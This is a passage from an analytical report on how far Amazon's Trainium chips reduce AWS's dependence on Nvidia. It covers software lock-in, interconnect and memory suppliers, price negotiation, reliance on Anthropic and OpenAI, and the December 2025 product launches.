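AWS can move Bedrock work from GPUs to Trainium without asking customers, because their software works the same way whichever chip produces the answer. It can't do that for customers who rent servers and run their own programs. Many of those programs rely on Nvidia's CUDA, which Chen and Patel consider far more mature than Trainium's software.

AWS is also building more of Nvidia's software into its own services. In November it added Nvidia's Dynamo to SageMaker HyperPod, a service for running large models. Dynamo can scale prefill and decode separately and send requests to servers that already hold the right KV cache. Buck quotes a Salesforce architect who expects to use it for all the company's models, including future ones. A company that builds its systems around Dynamo will have less reason to try Trainium later.

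AWS customers use GPUs for some work unrelated to language models, including 3D rendering, video processing and scientific simulation. GPUs are also taking over work from CPUs. Amazon says that on EMR, AWS's service for processing large datasets, GPUs are up to 3.7 times as fast as CPUs and offer 30% better price-performance. These figures imply that the GPU version costs about 2.8 times as much per hour, but the job is cheaper overall because it finishes sooner. The main Amazon chip that could compete for this work is Graviton, not Trainium.

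Amazon is itself one of these customers. Its robotics division is adopting Nvidia's Jetson computers and its Omniverse and Isaac software to develop warehouse robots. AWS and Nvidia also plan to build data centers with 100,000 GPUs for the US government's classified work. Those GPUs are only about 3% of the 3 million, but the plan specifies Nvidia's technology, so AWS can't simply substitute its own chips.

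Some younger companies have moved to Trainium. Odyssey, a startup that builds models to simulate physical environments, got nearly twice as much useful computing per dollar from Trainium as from the alternatives, according to Schultz. A startup with one main model can adapt it once and benefit for as long as it uses that model. A large company with hundreds of older programs would have to adapt each one, and the savings on a rarely used program might never cover the cost of adapting it.

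### Nvidia technology inside Amazon's systems

Nvidia could earn money from Amazon's own chips too. It lists Trainium4, Graviton and Nitro among the Amazon products that will support NVLink Fusion. A Trainium chip with both NVLink Fusion and NVHBM would get its fastest links and its memory technology from Nvidia, whose GPUs it competes with.

Amazon can still avoid this. It has its own links, NeuronLink, and Futuriom reports that Trainium4 will also support UALink, an open standard for connecting accelerators. As long as Amazon keeps developing these alternatives, it can drop NVLink if Nvidia's terms become unattractive. NVHBM would probably be harder to give up, because engineers have to design a chip for a particular type of memory, and switching to another type could take a year or more.

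The March agreement also covered Nvidia's networking equipment. Techzine calls this a significant step, since Amazon has traditionally relied on its own. 中华网 reports that AWS also plans to install Nvidia's Groq chips, even though its own Trainium3SR does the same kind of work.

Amazon also contributes technology to Nvidia's systems. AWS's Nvidia servers use Amazon's Nitro cards and EFA network, and the companies are adding Cedar, an open-source language for access rules that AWS developed, to Nvidia's software for running agents. AWS still depends more on Nvidia than Nvidia does on AWS, because Nvidia can sell GPUs to other clouds that use neither Nitro nor Cedar, while AWS has no other source of Nvidia's GPUs.

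### Bargaining power over price

A buyer can negotiate a lower price if it can credibly threaten to buy less. AWS and Nvidia have not published the prices in their agreements, so there is no direct evidence of whether Trainium has helped AWS get a discount. Current market conditions favor Nvidia. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 70% in its 2028 fiscal year, which covers most of calendar 2027, and that forecast already allows for limited supply, according to 권. If AWS canceled an order, Nvidia could probably sell the GPUs to someone else.

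AWS is a large but replaceable customer for Nvidia. A million GPUs a year at $53,000 each would be about 15% of Nvidia's current data center revenue, or 9% if that revenue grew by 70%.

AWS would also struggle to replace the GPUs at short notice. According to Prickett Morgan (2026), in *Why Shouldn't Amazon Spinoff AWS And Annapurna Labs?*, Jassy wrote in April that customers had already booked most of the Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity for the next two years. With so little Trainium to spare, AWS can't make a very convincing threat to use it instead of Nvidia's GPUs. Prickett Morgan presumes that most of AWS's GPU capacity is booked too.

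Over several years, Trainium should give AWS more leverage with Nvidia. AWS decides well in advance what to put in its data centers, and Nvidia has to consider that AWS could reserve more of the space for Trainium4. Even a 5% discount on $53 billion would save AWS $2.65 billion a year, without AWS having to install more Trainium chips.

### TSMC and the memory manufacturers

If AWS replaced Nvidia's GPUs with Trainium, it would still depend on the companies that supply both. TSMC manufactures Trainium3 on a 3-nanometer process, according to Introl's *Amazon's Trainium3 throws down the gauntlet in the AI chip wars*. TSMC also manufactures Nvidia's GPUs, including Rubin, which uses a 3-nanometer process too. A strike, an earthquake or a war that stopped production in Taiwan would therefore affect both kinds of chip.

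HBM comes from just three major manufacturers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Trainium3 actually needs more of it than Rubin for the same bandwidth:

| Chips with the same total bandwidth as 1 million Rubin GPUs | Number of chips | HBM compared with Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium3 | 4.5 million | 2.2 times as much |
| Trainium4 (projected) | 0.9 million | 10% less |

The extra memory can hold larger models and more users' KV caches. But a shortage of HBM would limit Trainium3 at least as much as it would limit Nvidia's GPUs. In October, Amazon listed the supply of memory chips among the risks to its financial forecast.

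Buying from Nvidia can even help AWS when manufacturing capacity is scarce. Amazon gets a share of TSMC's and the memory makers' output for its own chips, and its GPU orders let it benefit from Nvidia's much larger share too. If AWS stopped buying GPUs, those manufacturers would not automatically give Annapurna the capacity Nvidia had used for AWS.

### Whether Trainium replaces GPUs or adds to them

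The argument that Trainium will free AWS from Nvidia needs four premises:

1. Trainium can do the same work as Nvidia's GPUs at a lower cost.
2. Customers are willing to use it.
3. Amazon can get enough of the chips.
4. When work runs on Trainium, AWS buys fewer GPUs.

There is good evidence for the cost premise for inference compared with the GB300, but not compared with Vera Rubin. Anthropic and most Bedrock customers are willing to use Trainium, but most customers who depend on CUDA are not. Supply is a problem for now because so much capacity is already booked.

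The premise about buying fewer GPUs is the most doubtful. It would be true if AWS were dividing a fixed amount of work between the two kinds of chip. But customers are taking new capacity almost as fast as AWS installs it, so a new Trainium chip usually serves demand that AWS could not otherwise have met. Between March and August, AWS tripled its planned GPU purchases even though its Trainium business was growing quickly.

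Nvidia's share can fall while its sales to AWS rise. Suppose AWS installed 1 million accelerators one year, 600,000 of them from Nvidia, and 2.25 million the next year, 1 million of them from Nvidia. Nvidia's share would drop from 60% to 44%, but AWS would be buying 67% more Nvidia GPUs. AWS would be less dependent in the sense that it had more non-Nvidia capacity to fall back on if Nvidia stopped deliveries, but it would also have more customers whose work ran on GPUs.

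A fairer test is how many GPUs AWS would need without Trainium. In the AgentX benchmark, one Trainium3 did about as much work as one GPU in a GB300 system, so a million Trainium3 chips would replace about a million of those GPUs. By Nvidia's own results, however, a Vera Rubin GPU does about 11 times as much work, so the same Trainium3 chips would replace only about 90,000 of them. The number of Nvidia GPUs that Trainium replaces could therefore shrink quickly unless Amazon's chips improve as fast as Nvidia's.

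### Relying on Anthropic and OpenAI instead

Trainium also makes AWS dependent on a few very large customers. According to daily.dev, Anthropic's Claude was running on more than 1 million of the 1.4 million Trainium chips Amazon had deployed at the time, or over 70%.

OpenAI's commitment adds a second large customer, but two companies still account for most of the business. If we assume 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, the 7 gigawatts that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to would power about 4.7 million chips. At 1.25 million chips a year, AWS would need almost four years to install them. The number of chips could be lower if Trainium4 uses more power per chip or if Anthropic uses less than its maximum of 5 gigawatts.

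AWS's dependence on Anthropic as a customer carries different risks from its dependence on Nvidia as a supplier. If Nvidia raised its prices, AWS would have to pay more or install fewer GPUs. If Anthropic needed less capacity than planned, AWS would have to find other users for Trainium chips it had already paid for. That would be harder than finding users for GPUs, because most other AI companies have already written their software for Nvidia.

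Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs on a very large scale, so it can compare offers and demand better prices from AWS. OpenAI's first big agreement with AWS, in November 2025, was for Nvidia GPUs, and OpenAI could keep using them if Trainium fell short.

Contracts reduce the risk, because a customer normally has to pay for the capacity it has committed to. But they only help while the customer has the money. Anthropic and OpenAI both need their revenue to keep growing quickly to afford everything they have ordered from cloud companies. A slump in demand for AI could hit both at once, which limits the protection AWS gets from having two customers instead of one.

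For now, AWS could probably find other users for Trainium. Jassy said in October that short-term capacity on the previous generation of Trainium was selling for more than in the first half of the year. He also described AWS's $578 billion in contracted future business as diversified, although that total covers everything AWS sells. The more companies learn to use Trainium while capacity is scarce, the easier it will be for AWS to replace a large customer later.

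### What the December products change

None of the December products reduces every kind of dependence, and some also make AWS more useful to Nvidia.

| Product | How it could reduce dependence | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium3SR | AWS can offer fast decode on Bedrock without Nvidia's Groq chips, and decode needs less HBM | It is in limited preview, and AWS still plans to install Groq chips |
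| Trainium4 | It could lower Nvidia's share of new computing power and give AWS a better alternative in price negotiations | It arrives in late 2027, may use Nvidia's links and needs twice as much HBM per chip as Trainium3 |
| Graviton5 | AWS has its own alternative to Nvidia's Vera CPU for agents' tools | It mainly replaces Intel and AMD processors |
| Nitro v7 | AWS needs less of Nvidia's networking equipment | It also makes AWS a better place to rent Nvidia GPUs |
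| Ergo | Amazon has a model of its own to run on Trainium, so it relies a little less on Anthropic and OpenAI | It also runs on Nvidia GPUs |

Trainium3SR has the most immediate effect because Bedrock customers can use it without changing their software. Trainium4 matters more in the long run because it is the only one of the five that could replace Nvidia's main GPUs in both training and inference.

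Ergo could also help Nvidia. In Nvidia's first benchmarks, the model performed 10 times better on Vera Rubin than on the GB300 at high speeds per user. A customer who chooses Ergo because it is free to download may run it on Nvidia hardware, in AWS or elsewhere.

### How the two companies describe the relationship

Nvidia's public answer to Trainium is that customers want its platform, including on Amazon's cloud. In the August announcement, chief executive Jensen Huang said the larger order "reflects customers' demand for NVIDIA's platform on AWS". Nvidia also argues that customers need more than a chip. "Large-scale AI requires a full-stack approach," Buck said in a statement quoted in ETCentric's *Amazon Rolls Out New AI Chips, UltraServers and AI Factories* (2025). Nvidia uses "full stack" to mean its GPUs, CPUs, networking and software together, so a cheaper accelerator would replace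 only one part.

AWS says it wants to offer both Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. Garman told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Trainium is best for some uses and Nvidia's GPUs for others, and that "we want to have all of those available", according to Futuriom. In August, Amazon described the additional GPUs as a complement to its own chips and said customers could use the two together.

Both companies have commercial reasons to sound friendly. AWS needs GPUs that Nvidia could sell to its competitors, and Nvidia doesn't want one of its largest customers to put more effort into replacing it. But it also makes sense for AWS to offer both Nvidia's GPUs and its own chips. A customer that can't get GPUs from AWS may take its data and the rest of its business to another cloud, while a Bedrock customer rarely cares which chip produced the answer. AWS can therefore move Bedrock to its own cheaper chips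 and keep renting GPUs to customers who want them.
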